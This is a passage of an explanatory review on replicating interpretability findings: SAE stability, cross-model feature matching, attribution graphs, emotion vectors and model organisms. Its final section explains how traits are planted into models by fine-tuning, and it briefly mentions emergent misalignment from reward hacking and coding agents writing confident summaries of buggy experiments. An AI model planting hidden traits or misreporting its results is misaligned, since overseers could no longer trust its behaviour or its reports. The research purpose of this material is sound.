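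Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 latents. For each latent in one reference SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of them. This figure can't be compared directly with the 42% from Pythia, because the model, the place in the model and the SAE size all differ, and Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to match.

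A latent counted as stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. Results differed greatly between types of SAE, as the table shows for SAEs of similar sparsity. The hierarchical version of TopK trains one SAE to work at several sparsity levels.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
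| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The SAEs that reconstructed activations best were the least stable. This helps explain a disagreement in the literature. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies found over 90% of latents shared between seeds on GPT-2, but those studies used smaller ReLU SAEs. The difference in stability also affects comparisons between Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs and Qwen-Scope's TopK SAEs. If TopK is less stable on those models too, a latent is more likely to be missing from the Qwen SAE by chance.

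### What the unstable latents do

It would be a serious problem if reconstructing activations depended heavily on the unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by removing some latents from the reconstruction. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make the test fairer. Even so, removing them reduced the explained variance only slightly and had a modest effect on next-token prediction, while removing stable latents did much more damage.

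Stable and unstable latents also tend to respond to different things. Labels for unstable latents often mention spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", while labels for stable ones more often mention phrases or grammatical roles. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. In a test with 100 latents, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart 88% of the time from the labels alone. A latent labeled as a broad grammatical pattern is therefore more likely to be stable than one labeled as a word fragment, although a label can't establish whether a particular latent is stable.

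The decoder directions of unstable latents lie mostly in a smaller part of the activation space, and this part is similar from one seed to the next, so these latents aren't simply noise. As a rough analogy, two surveyors can describe the same plain without sharing an axis, one using north and east and the other north-east and south-east.

Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dataset to see whether this could happen in an SAE. Each activation was a vector of 32 numbers that combined eight of 100 known features. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds nearly always recovered the 80, but a latent for one of the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a crowded plane is enough to produce unstable latents, but not that all unstable latents in language models arise this way.

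In a replication, the second SAE may still capture the same information even if none of its latents matches the original one. If the original finding is about an unstable latent, it makes more sense to test whether the second SAE's latents can jointly represent the same direction than to search for a single counterpart.

### Untrained models as a control

Readable labels are not enough to confirm that an SAE has found something the model learned. One test is to train an SAE on a model whose weights are still random. Such a model has learned nothing about language, but some of the structure in the text it reads passes through to its activations. Gerasimov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs trained on random transformers still received plausible labels.

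In a repeat of the test with a randomly initialised GPT-2, automatic scoring could again rate the labels highly. Recurrence across seeds, however, clearly separated the two models. The trained GPT-2 had many stable latents over a wide range of similarity thresholds, while the random one had a far smaller share of them and most of its latents were unstable.

A good label is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned. Recurrence is better evidence, at least by this test. A study that reports many interpretable latents should also report how many the same procedure finds in an untrained copy of the model.

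### What more training data changes

More training makes latents more reproducible, but some remain unstable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable latents fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens, though the stable share was still rising slowly.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on much less data (5, 25 or 50 million tokens) and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent, and also reported the share of latents whose encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner, however low the similarity. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more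 than others.

| Training tokens | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

The smaller SAEs' reconstruction was already close to the reference with 5 million tokens, and very close with 25 million or more, but most of their latents still differed from the reference. Agreement on a partner also doesn't guarantee that two latents respond to similar text. In one low-similarity pair, the smaller SAE's latent responded to the word "average" and nearby statistics, while its partner responded to mathematical formatting.

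These experiments varied the data but not the seed. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latents have the same index in both SAEs (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). Each SAE has at least 16,000 latents, so this would be very unlikely by chance, and the SAEs probably started from the same random weights. If so, SAEs that differed in both seed and data might agree even less.

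### Are latents the right units?

Reproducibility across seeds doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's basic features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) argues that latents aren't canonical, meaning that they aren't a single correct list of basic parts. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary, the latents vary with the size of the SAE, and latents from SAEs of different sizes can be merged into one SAE. Paulo and Belrose describe another of the paper's results, in which a "meta-SAE" breaks an SAE's latents into more specific pieces. As an invented example, a latent for Paris might combine directions for France, cities and capitals.

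This objection would hold even if every seed produced the same latents. Because of feature splitting, a small SAE might always learn one latent for legal language and a larger SAE might always learn several. Both results would be reproducible, but they would give different counts of the model's legal features.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses. In their position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should aim for independent runs to converge on equivalent sets of features and should routinely measure whether they do. They propose a score that averages the similarity of matched latents across runs, and reached 0.80 with TopK SAEs on language-model activations.

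The average similarity of 0.80 is consistent with the lower shares above because it doesn't measure how many latents match. If half the latents had a similarity of 1.0 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7.

Later results show that ReLU SAEs are very consistent but reconstruct activations less well. Gerasimov and colleagues also changed the training loss to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little, which reduced instability but made reconstruction substantially worse. They cite Bhalla and colleagues (2026), who argue that some concepts occupy several dimensions and have more than one valid set of SAE directions. If so, forcing every run to learn the same set would produce agreement without making that set more correct.

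Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the latents that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary SAE and explained nearly as much variance. The method requires training several SAEs first, so it is more practical for groups that release SAEs than for those that download them.

Consistency across seeds seems like a sensible minimum requirement for replicating claims about individual latents. If a latent disappears when an SAE is retrained on the same model with a new seed, nobody should expect to find it in another model's SAE.

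### Matching latents between models

Cosine similarity no longer works when the SAEs belong to different models. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions and Pythia-160M's have 768, so the dot product is undefined. Even when the dimensions match, each model develops its own coordinates during training, so the tenth coordinate in one doesn't correspond to the tenth in the other.

Researchers instead run both models on the same text and compare when the latents are active. For example, if a latent in one model has strengths of 0, 5, 0, 0 and 3 on five tokens, a latent in another model with strengths of 0, 10, 0, 0 and 6 has a Pearson correlation of 1 with it, because correlation ignores the overall scale. A latent with strengths of 0, 3, 0, 0 and 5 is active on the same tokens but has a correlation of 0.81 with the first, because it responds most strongly to a different token.

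This method requires models that split text into the same tokens, and enough text for rare latents to be active many times. Unlike cosine similarity, it measures whether two latents are active together, which may happen because they represent the same property or because they represent different properties that usually occur together in the text.

### Transformers and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used this method to compare Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size. Unlike Pythia, which is a transformer, Mamba has no attention heads and carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token. Any features the two models share therefore can't depend on the details of attention.

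The researchers trained a ReLU SAE with about 25,000 latents on every layer of Pythia and Mamba, then ran both models on a million tokens. For each Pythia latent, they recorded its highest correlation with any Mamba latent. These correlations averaged 0.74, and over 30% of them were above 0.95. The researchers found almost no similarity when they compared individual neurons instead of latents.

Two controls estimated how high the score could realistically be without a change of architecture. New SAEs trained on the same Pythia model with a different seed gave an average best correlation of 0.81, and comparing Pythia with a sibling trained from another seed gave 0.76. Mamba's 0.74 is 0.26 below a perfect score, and 0.19 of that gap appears when only the SAE changes. Retraining the language model accounts for roughly another 0.05, and switching to Mamba for about 0.02.

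The last step is probably somewhat larger than it appears. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so each Pythia latent had twice as many candidate matches in Mamba as in the Pythia sibling, which made a high correlation more likely.

The very high correlations are also less impressive than they sound. Wang and colleagues found that pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly latents for single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Almost any network could have such latents, because the identity of each token is already in the input. Repeating the comparison with an untrained Mamba would measure how much of the score comes from token identity alone. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, in part because two latents can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it.

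Other results suggest similarity beyond single tokens. Matched features tended to appear at the same relative depth. For example, layer 6 of Pythia corresponded to about layer 12 of Mamba. Mamba also has an induction circuit that resembles the one in transformers, although it often stores information about a token at the next token's position.

### Similar arrangements of features

Even if individual latents don't match, two models might arrange their features in similar ways. In one model the direction for "January" might be close to that for "February" and far from that for "anger", and the same might be true in the other. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in four steps:

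1. Run both models on the same text and pair each latent in one with its most correlated latent in the other.
2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, pairs whose five strongest tokens have none in common, and pairs in which several latents chose the same partner.
3. Measure how similarly the two models arrange the decoder directions of the remaining pairs.
4. Shuffle the pairs at random and measure again, to find out what score to expect by chance.

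They used two measures in step 3. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all the latents in each model and checks whether the two lists have a similar order. If the distances from January to February, February to anger and January to anger are 0.5, 1.3 and 1.4 in one model and 2, 5 and 6 in the other, the order is the same, so the score is 1. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each model's directions to their main axes, finds the combinations of axes that correlate most strongly across the pairs, and averages those correlations.

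For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. The RSA score was only 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. The models' main axes therefore correspond quite well, but the distances between individual features agree only loosely. Middle layers generally scored highest, and the first layer never scored significantly above chance.

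Groups of related latents also scored well. Between one layer of Pythia-70M and one of Pythia-160M, 24 pairs related to emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83. Shuffling the pairs gave a baseline of 0.15, compared with 0.05 for 228 pairs related to time. Small groups are easier to align by chance, so the scores mean little without their baselines. Between Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, the 21 pairs related to countries scored 0.39 against a baseline of 0.17, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

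The shuffled baseline shows that the pairing matters, but not that the selected pairs represent the whole SAE. Step 2 typically kept about 20% of the latents, and just 7% in a comparison of two Llama models. Lan and colleagues found that removing the punctuation pairs raised the scores considerably. They thought those pairs were probably bad matches, which is plausible, but removing them means that the high scores describe only the latents that already seemed to correspond. The result is good evidence that related models share some of the structure of their feature spaces, but much weaker evidence about the other 80% or so of latents.

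### Whether matching latents do the same job

Latents that respond to the same thing may still differ in how much the model relies on them. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested this with latents for single tokens, because it is easy to tell whether two of them represent the same thing. They selected latents whose decoder direction closely matched the model's vector for one token. Wherever such a latent was active, they subtracted its contribution and measured the change in that token's logit. They compared this change with the effect of removing other latents of similar strength.

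The token's logit fell significantly more than in the controls in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model with one set of SAEs. Removing a latent from a late layer mostly changed the output directly, while removing one from an early layer disrupted later layers more.

Cho and colleagues also measured how often the model seemed to compensate for the latent's removal. They decoded each layer's activation as if it were the final layer's and ranked the possible tokens. They counted a latent as recovered if its token's rank after the removal was at most about twice its original rank.

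| Model | SAEs | Layers with a significant drop | Recovered latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Google DeepMind | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google DeepMind | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google DeepMind | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

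They emphasise that Llama Scope's latents nearly always had a substitute, unlike those of the other SAEs. But Llama Scope was used only on the two 8B models in the last rows, and the other SAEs were used only on other models, so the difference could come from the models. The two sets of SAEs for Gemma 3 1B allow a cleaner comparison. With Google DeepMind's SAEs, a researcher would conclude that single-token latents matter in about a third of the layers. With the BatchTopK SAEs, the same test gives nearly three quarters.

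When Cho and colleagues matched 627 latents by token across the two Gemma models, removing the BatchTopK version of a latent did more damage than removing Google DeepMind's JumpReLU version. But in a smaller test at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs of the same width, JumpReLU latents mattered more than TopK ones. The activation function alone therefore can't explain the first result. Differences in training data, width or other details of the recipe may have contributed, but the cause is unclear. A second SAE for the first model is also a useful control when comparing the effects of ablation.

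## Repeating findings from closed models on open ones

Anthropic has published several well-known findings about the internals of its Claude models, but it doesn't release their weights. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the experiments on Claude and can only try to replicate the findings in an open model. This tests whether the findings apply to language models more broadly, but it can't show whether Anthropic was right about Claude. The original study could still be wrong if a replication succeeds on Google's Gemma, and a failure on Gemma may only mean that the two models differ.

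### Building an attribution graph

The best-documented case is the attribution graph, a diagram of which latents influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method in March 2025, and a companion paper from Anthropic used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. It has five steps:

1. Train transcoders to imitate the model's MLP layers.
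2. Run the model on a prompt and record the active latents, the attention patterns and the transcoders' errors.
3. Hold the attention patterns fixed and compute how much each input token, latent and error contributes to later latents and to the output.
4. Prune the nodes and edges that matter least.
5. Group similar latents by hand, then intervene on the real model to see whether it behaves as the graph predicts.

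Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The imitation of layer l's MLP output is a sum over the layers up to l:

ŷ(l) = W(1→l) a(1) + W(2→l) a(2) + … + W(l→l) a(l)

Here a(k) holds the strengths of the latents that read from layer k, and W(k→l) holds the directions they write into layer l. One cross-layer latent can replace several near-copies in successive layers, which simplifies the graph.

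If the transcoders replaced the MLPs, their errors would accumulate. Ameisen and colleagues tried this on an 18-layer test model, using prompts that excluded easy predictions, and the version with their largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original model only half the time. For each prompt, they therefore add back the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoders' approximation, and these differences become error nodes in the graph. The output then matches the model's exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the transcoders and the model compute the answer in the same way.

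With the attention patterns and the model's internal scaling factors fixed, the direct influence of a latent s on a later latent t is a simple product:

influence of s on t = strength of s × weight from s to t

The weight adds up all the direct routes from s to t, and the input to t is the sum of all the influences on it. In an invented example, a "Texas" latent has a strength of 5 and a weight of 0.4 to a "say Austin" latent, so its influence is 2.0. A "capital" latent contributes 1.5, the token "Dallas" 0.8 and an error node 0.7, for a total of 5.0. With a threshold of 3.5, "say Austin" is active. Without "Texas" the total would be 3.0, so the graph predicts that suppressing "Texas" will switch "say Austin" off. The error node's 0.7, or 14% of the total, is unexplained.

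Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and causes a 20% drop in the share of behaviour that the graph explains. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so step 5 needs a lot of human judgement.

The interventions mostly agree with the graphs. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to compute the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for the final 6, the output changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing the latents for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the same way would have given 92.

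### Open versions of the method

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available to outsiders two months later. The library, circuit-tracer, initially worked with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and a website hosted by Neuronpedia let people make graphs without writing code. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes using the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The user supplies a model, a set of transcoders for it and a single prompt, and doesn't need the matched pairs of prompts that patching requires.

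In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published an account of what several groups had found with the method, written by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. By then circuit-tracer also supported Qwen3-4B, EleutherAI had released a separate library called Attribute, and Goodfire had written its own version for internal use. Visitors to Neuronpedia had generated over 7,000 graphs.

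The best-known example is the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku went from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The graph for Gemma 2 2B had the same intermediate step, with "Texas" latents active first and contributing to "say Austin" latents. It also had shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin.

This replication changed both the model, from Claude to Gemma, and the transcoders, from cross-layer ones to ordinary ones that are each confined to one layer. The intermediate "Texas" step still appeared, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to Claude or to one kind of transcoder. The graph doesn't establish how much Gemma relies on that step, because a small model could have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin and still activate "Texas" along the way. Testing this requires suppressing "Texas" and measuring how much of the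 preference for "Austin" remains.

Lindsey and colleagues say the groups reproduced many of the original findings, but that small models tend to have less interesting behaviours to study. That limits what has replicated so far. Anthropic's paper on Haiku also covered planning and the suppression of made-up answers, and a model with 1 or 2 billion parameters may do little of either.

### The greater-than task with a different tool

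Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used attribution graphs to study a circuit that researchers already partly understood. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small favours two-digit endings above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had studied this task in the same model using different methods in 2023, and found MLP neurons that together lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of later ones.

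The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 latents and built a graph for the prompt with 1711. For each of the ten most likely next tokens, they took the 16 most influential latents. They then repeated the earlier study's main measurement on these latents, calculating how much each one raised or lowered the score of every possible ending across about 100 prompts with different starting years.

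Many latents did favour larger numbers, but they looked less like a general comparison than the 2023 neurons had:

| Latent | Starting years for which it matters | Effect on the ending |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all | Favours endings above about 60, even when the war starts in 1790 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | Favours endings from about 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Favours endings around 11 |
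| 402486 | Below 27 | Favours small endings, the opposite of what the task needs |
| 399423 | Odd years | Favours even endings |

The last of these also responds just before the second half of other contrasting pairs, as in "pros and". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general, including odd versus even.

The comparison can't establish that GPT-2 small uses a collection of special cases or that the earlier account was too simple. Goodfire chose its latents using one prompt, while the 2023 study pooled results from many, so latents that matter only for 1711 were more likely to be selected. Lindsey and colleagues think the latents' narrowness probably comes from how training rewards sparse transcoders. Goodfire proposes choosing latents using all 100 prompts in later work, which would show how much of the difference remains.

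Goodfire also found that some latents' effects on the task did not match their activity in ordinary text. Latent 349410 affected the task only when the starting year was 11, but in ordinary text it was active before many numbers under 30. A label based on either kind of evidence alone would have been misleading.

### What the graphs leave out

The greater-than result may reflect a broader problem that Lindsey and colleagues call shattered geometry. Other work suggests that language models arrange numbers along a shape like a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead contain separate latents for particular combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information, but not for preserving the shape in which the model stores it. If one team reports a helix in Llama and another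 reports a lookup table in Claude, the two models may still be adding numbers in the same way.

Each graph also covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. One matching graph is therefore a small success for a replication, and a fair test requires checking for the same graph on prompts about many cities and states.

Lindsey and colleagues add that error nodes are often too prominent to let anyone trace the important circuits. They measure this with a "replacement score", the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens instead of error nodes. A replication should report the score for each model. If the second model's score is much lower, a step that seems to be missing from that model could easily be hidden in the error nodes.

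Another limitation is that the method holds attention patterns fixed, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why a head attended where it did. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced support for a newer method from the group OpenMOSS that adds interpretable attention units to the graph. When this support launched in April 2026, Neuronpedia offered these graphs only for Qwen3-1.7B.

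### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Transcoders may not be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of SAE latents with circuits of individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons had used the values in an MLP's output, each of which mixes many neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before this mixing, and the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

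Neurons still fell short of SAEs when scored with integrated gradients, but matched them when scored with relevance patching. With the latter method, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement, and removing them left the model with almost none of its preference for the right verb. The comparison covered only SAEs and mainly one simple task, so it doesn't show whether neurons would match cross-layer transcoders.

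The same paper repeated the Texas example in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Automatic tracing selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which matched the groups from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state.

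The intermediate step has now been found in three models using three kinds of unit, a strong record for a finding that began on a closed model. The match between the groups is less impressive than it sounds, though, because the researchers knew which six groups they were looking for when they chose 23 neurons out of 257, and they chose the strength of the intervention separately for each group. In a better test, they adjusted a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions about different cities, which in most cases made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

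Neuron circuits have a practical advantage for replication because they work on open models without released transcoders. They also have no error nodes. The neurons do need descriptions, but Arora and colleagues could use an existing set for Llama.

One published attempt to explain GPT-2 small used an older method that connects SAE latents from different layers using gradients, with poor results. On five short prompts, such as "Make America Great", the most influential latent pointed to the model's actual next word in only two cases, and the latents feeding into those two made little sense. The researchers concluded that explanations have to use units that span several layers. Later results count against this, because the Texas step appeared in Gemma with single-layer transcoders and in Llama with plain neurons. Five prompts in one small model are also weak evidence against a method. The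 result still helps correct the impression left by published graphs, which tend to be the ones that made sense.

### Emotion concepts in Claude and in open models

The second case is more recent, and Anthropic has not supplied tools for it in the same way. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotion concepts as directions in its activations. These directions are active in contexts that fit the emotion, predict the model's preferences, and change its behaviour when researchers steer with them.

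Each emotion vector is the average activation on many model-written stories about one emotion, minus an average from other text. Principal component analysis can then find the direction along which the vectors for different emotions differ most. In Claude, this direction has a correlation of 0.81 with valence, or how pleasant an emotion is.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Vectors in Open-Source LLMs*, found much the same in two small open models. The highest correlation at any layer was 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma 4 E4B. But in the Gemma model, valence was strong in early layers and faded towards the later ones. A team that looked only at a late layer, perhaps because that layer worked in Claude, could have reported a failure.

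*Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), a self-published report, repeats the experiment with 171 emotions on the much larger Gemma 4 31B. The main direction accounted for 32–39% of the variation among the vectors at every layer from 5 to 55. This is compatible with the result for the smaller Gemma, because a direction can account for a steady share of the variation while its link to valence weakens.

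Valence is also an easy test. Pleasant and unpleasant words occur in different contexts in ordinary text, so almost any system that learns from text might separate them. The claims about behaviour are harder to replicate, and the open models differ more on them. According to a forum post, *I used this repo to partially replicate Anthropic's emotion...*, results for Llama 3.3 70B were mostly similar to Claude's. The large exception was that, at the assistant's position in the conversation, Llama's emotion representations had a correlation of 0.63 with the user's emotion, compared with 0.11 in Claude. Llama has similar vectors but doesn't keep the user's emotion separate from its own side of the conversation as Claude seems to.

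When a repeat on an open model gives a different result, missing details about the original method make the difference hard to interpret. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, which describes a repeat on Llama 3.1 8B, notes that Anthropic published no code for the original study. The paper's author had to choose several settings, including how many layers to steer and at which tokens. If a steering experiment fails with guessed settings, those settings may be the cause.

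### How far to trust a draft replication

Zach Goldfine's draft replication of the emotions paper is the widest attempt so far and the least finished. It covers six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Goldfine produced it with MechInterp-Replication, a software harness he built that lets a coding agent such as Claude Code repeat a paper's experiments on a chosen open model, check the results and submit them to a shared collection. Lin and colleagues featured the draft in April 2026, with a table of results by model and a link to a separate review.

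Goldfine calls the repeat a draft and says he built the harness while learning interpretability research from an online course. Lin and colleagues still wanted the harness to generate notebooks for quick reruns, and wanted someone to compare its output with replications done by hand. Until someone makes that comparison, nobody knows how often the harness reports a success or failure that a careful researcher would not.

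*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) argues that reviewers who read only the write-up of an interpretability study end up judging how appealing the story is, and proposes also running the code as part of the evaluation. This is especially important for a coding agent's work, since an agent can write a confident summary of an experiment that contains a bug.

The six models also provide less independent evidence than they appear to, because a bug in the shared harness would probably affect all of them and look like a consistent finding, much like the rd8 mutation in laboratory mice. A reader could check for such a bug by recomputing one vector for one model with separate code, and by running the harness on shuffled emotion labels, where it ought to find nothing. For now the draft is a good list of experiments to rerun, but readers shouldn't give it as much weight as van der Ben and colleagues'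 results.

### When the open model is much smaller

Most of these open models have under 10 billion parameters. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 is presumably far larger. Replicating a finding on a small model is quite informative, because it shows that the finding doesn't depend on Claude's scale or training. A failure to replicate has at least four possible explanations: the small model can't do the task, it does the task another way, the tool works less well on it, or the original finding was wrong.

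The first two steps in sorting these out take little effort. One is to check, as usual, that the small model can do the task at all. If it can, the next is to try the tool on something the model is known to represent, such as the language of a passage. If the tool misses this too, it is probably at fault.

Testing several sizes from one model family can help show whether a replication failed because of model size. If an effect is absent at 1 billion parameters, weak at 8 billion and clear at 70 billion, the failures in smaller models were probably due to their size. If it is absent at every size, the effect may depend on something else about Claude, and chat training is an obvious candidate. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) used emotion vectors from the base and chat versions of six models, a design that can separate the effect of chat training from that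 of architecture. None of the models has more than 8 billion parameters, so the design can't show whether the findings hold for large models.

Anthropic's Lindsey added a vector for some concept to Claude's activations and asked whether the model noticed anything. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* repeated the experiment on an open model so large that size is unlikely to explain the failure. It reports no success by Lindsey's strict criterion, even after the author varied the layer and the strength of the added vector. The author concludes that this kind of introspection isn't a general property of large chat models, and suspects that Claude's comes from Anthropic's training of the Assistant character.

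The first conclusion is reasonable if the test was sensitive enough, but the second goes beyond the evidence, since Claude and Llama differ in many other ways. The result also depends on the criterion used. The post cites Lederman and Mahowald, who found that large open models could detect that something was wrong without identifying the concept. In another study it cites, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model showed some signs of introspection when the researchers gave it suitable context and measured shifts in its token scores instead of its answers. So the finding partly carries over to open models, and reporting only that Llama failed would have hidden that.

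When outside researchers fail to replicate a Claude finding on an open model, they can't be sure that they didn't misread the method, because they can't run their own code on Claude to confirm that it detects the original effect. Anthropic could remove much of this doubt by running its code on one open model and publishing the code and the result. An outside team could then reproduce that result exactly before moving on to a new model, and would know that any later failure didn't come from misreading the method.

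## How model organisms are built and used to test interpretability tools

A team that finds nothing in an ordinary model often can't tell whether its tool failed or there was nothing to find. The makers of a model organism know which trait they planted, so they can score a tool by how much it helps an investigator identify the trait. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls this the tool's uplift:

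uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

If an investigator identifies the trait in 40% of attempts by chatting with the model, and in 55% when also using an SAE, the SAE's uplift is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the chat-only rate matters because some traits are obvious in conversation, and any tool would appear to work on those. The same paper notes that it is unclear whether uplift on planted traits carries over to traits that arise in ordinary training.

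Organisms have a second use. Researchers can plant one trait in several models and check whether the same internal parts produce it each time.

### Kinds of model organism

Researchers now use "model organism" for at least three kinds of model, which answer different questions:

| Kind | Example | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinarily trained model | Gemma 2, which many groups study | How language models normally work |
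| Knockout | A chat model trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests | What the missing training step does |
| Trait model | A model trained to favour one country's interests | The trait, or the tools for finding it |

In biology, a knockout is an animal in which researchers have disabled a particular gene. A commenter on Rhys Ward's post *three types of model organism* (2026) suggested counting models trained without a particular step as knockouts and calling deliberately constructed ones "trait models".

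Ward's post sorts organisms by purpose instead. Worst-case organisms make a problem as hard as possible to stress-test a safety technique. Natural organisms come from a realistic change to ordinary training and show how a failure could arise. Researchers build constructed organisms by any means that produces the behaviour they fear, to study how such a model behaves. Researchers train both worst-case and constructed organisms directly for the trait, and one commenter couldn't see the difference between them. The reply was that worst-case organisms have to be difficult and constructed ones have to be realistic, but neither kind has to be both.

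An organism's purpose affects what a test result means. If a tool works on a worst-case organism, it should also work on a real model with the same trait, as long as the organism really is the harder of the two. Another commenter doubted that researchers can rely on this, and argued that they can use organisms to show that a failure is possible but not to prove that it is absent.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* suggests choosing organisms whose training resembles a plausible history of the model people worry about, because their internal representations should then be roughly similar to that model's. It also recommends organisms that take few resources to make, and acknowledges that these aims conflict. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* likewise argues for more natural organisms. But most of the organisms researchers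 have used to test tools are trait models, because they are the quickest way to get a known answer.

### Planting a trait

There are three common ways to plant a trait. One example of a trait, from a 2026 test suite, is becoming defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects.

In transcript distillation, researchers fine-tune the base model on conversations that demonstrate the trait. They usually generate these conversations by instructing another model to act out the trait. For example, a user might call a toaster useless and the assistant might defend it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the suite, used 3,000 demonstrations for each trait and mixed in 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the model would behave normally the rest of the time.

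Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on texts that describe a trait. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues generated 40,000 documents per trait about invented evaluations of a fictional model called PRISM-4. A document might report that testers had noticed PRISM-4 defending a chair against insults. When the researchers told the fine-tuned model that it was PRISM-4, it behaved as the documents described.

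Preference training uses better and worse answers to the same prompt. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common version, the quantity that training increases is:

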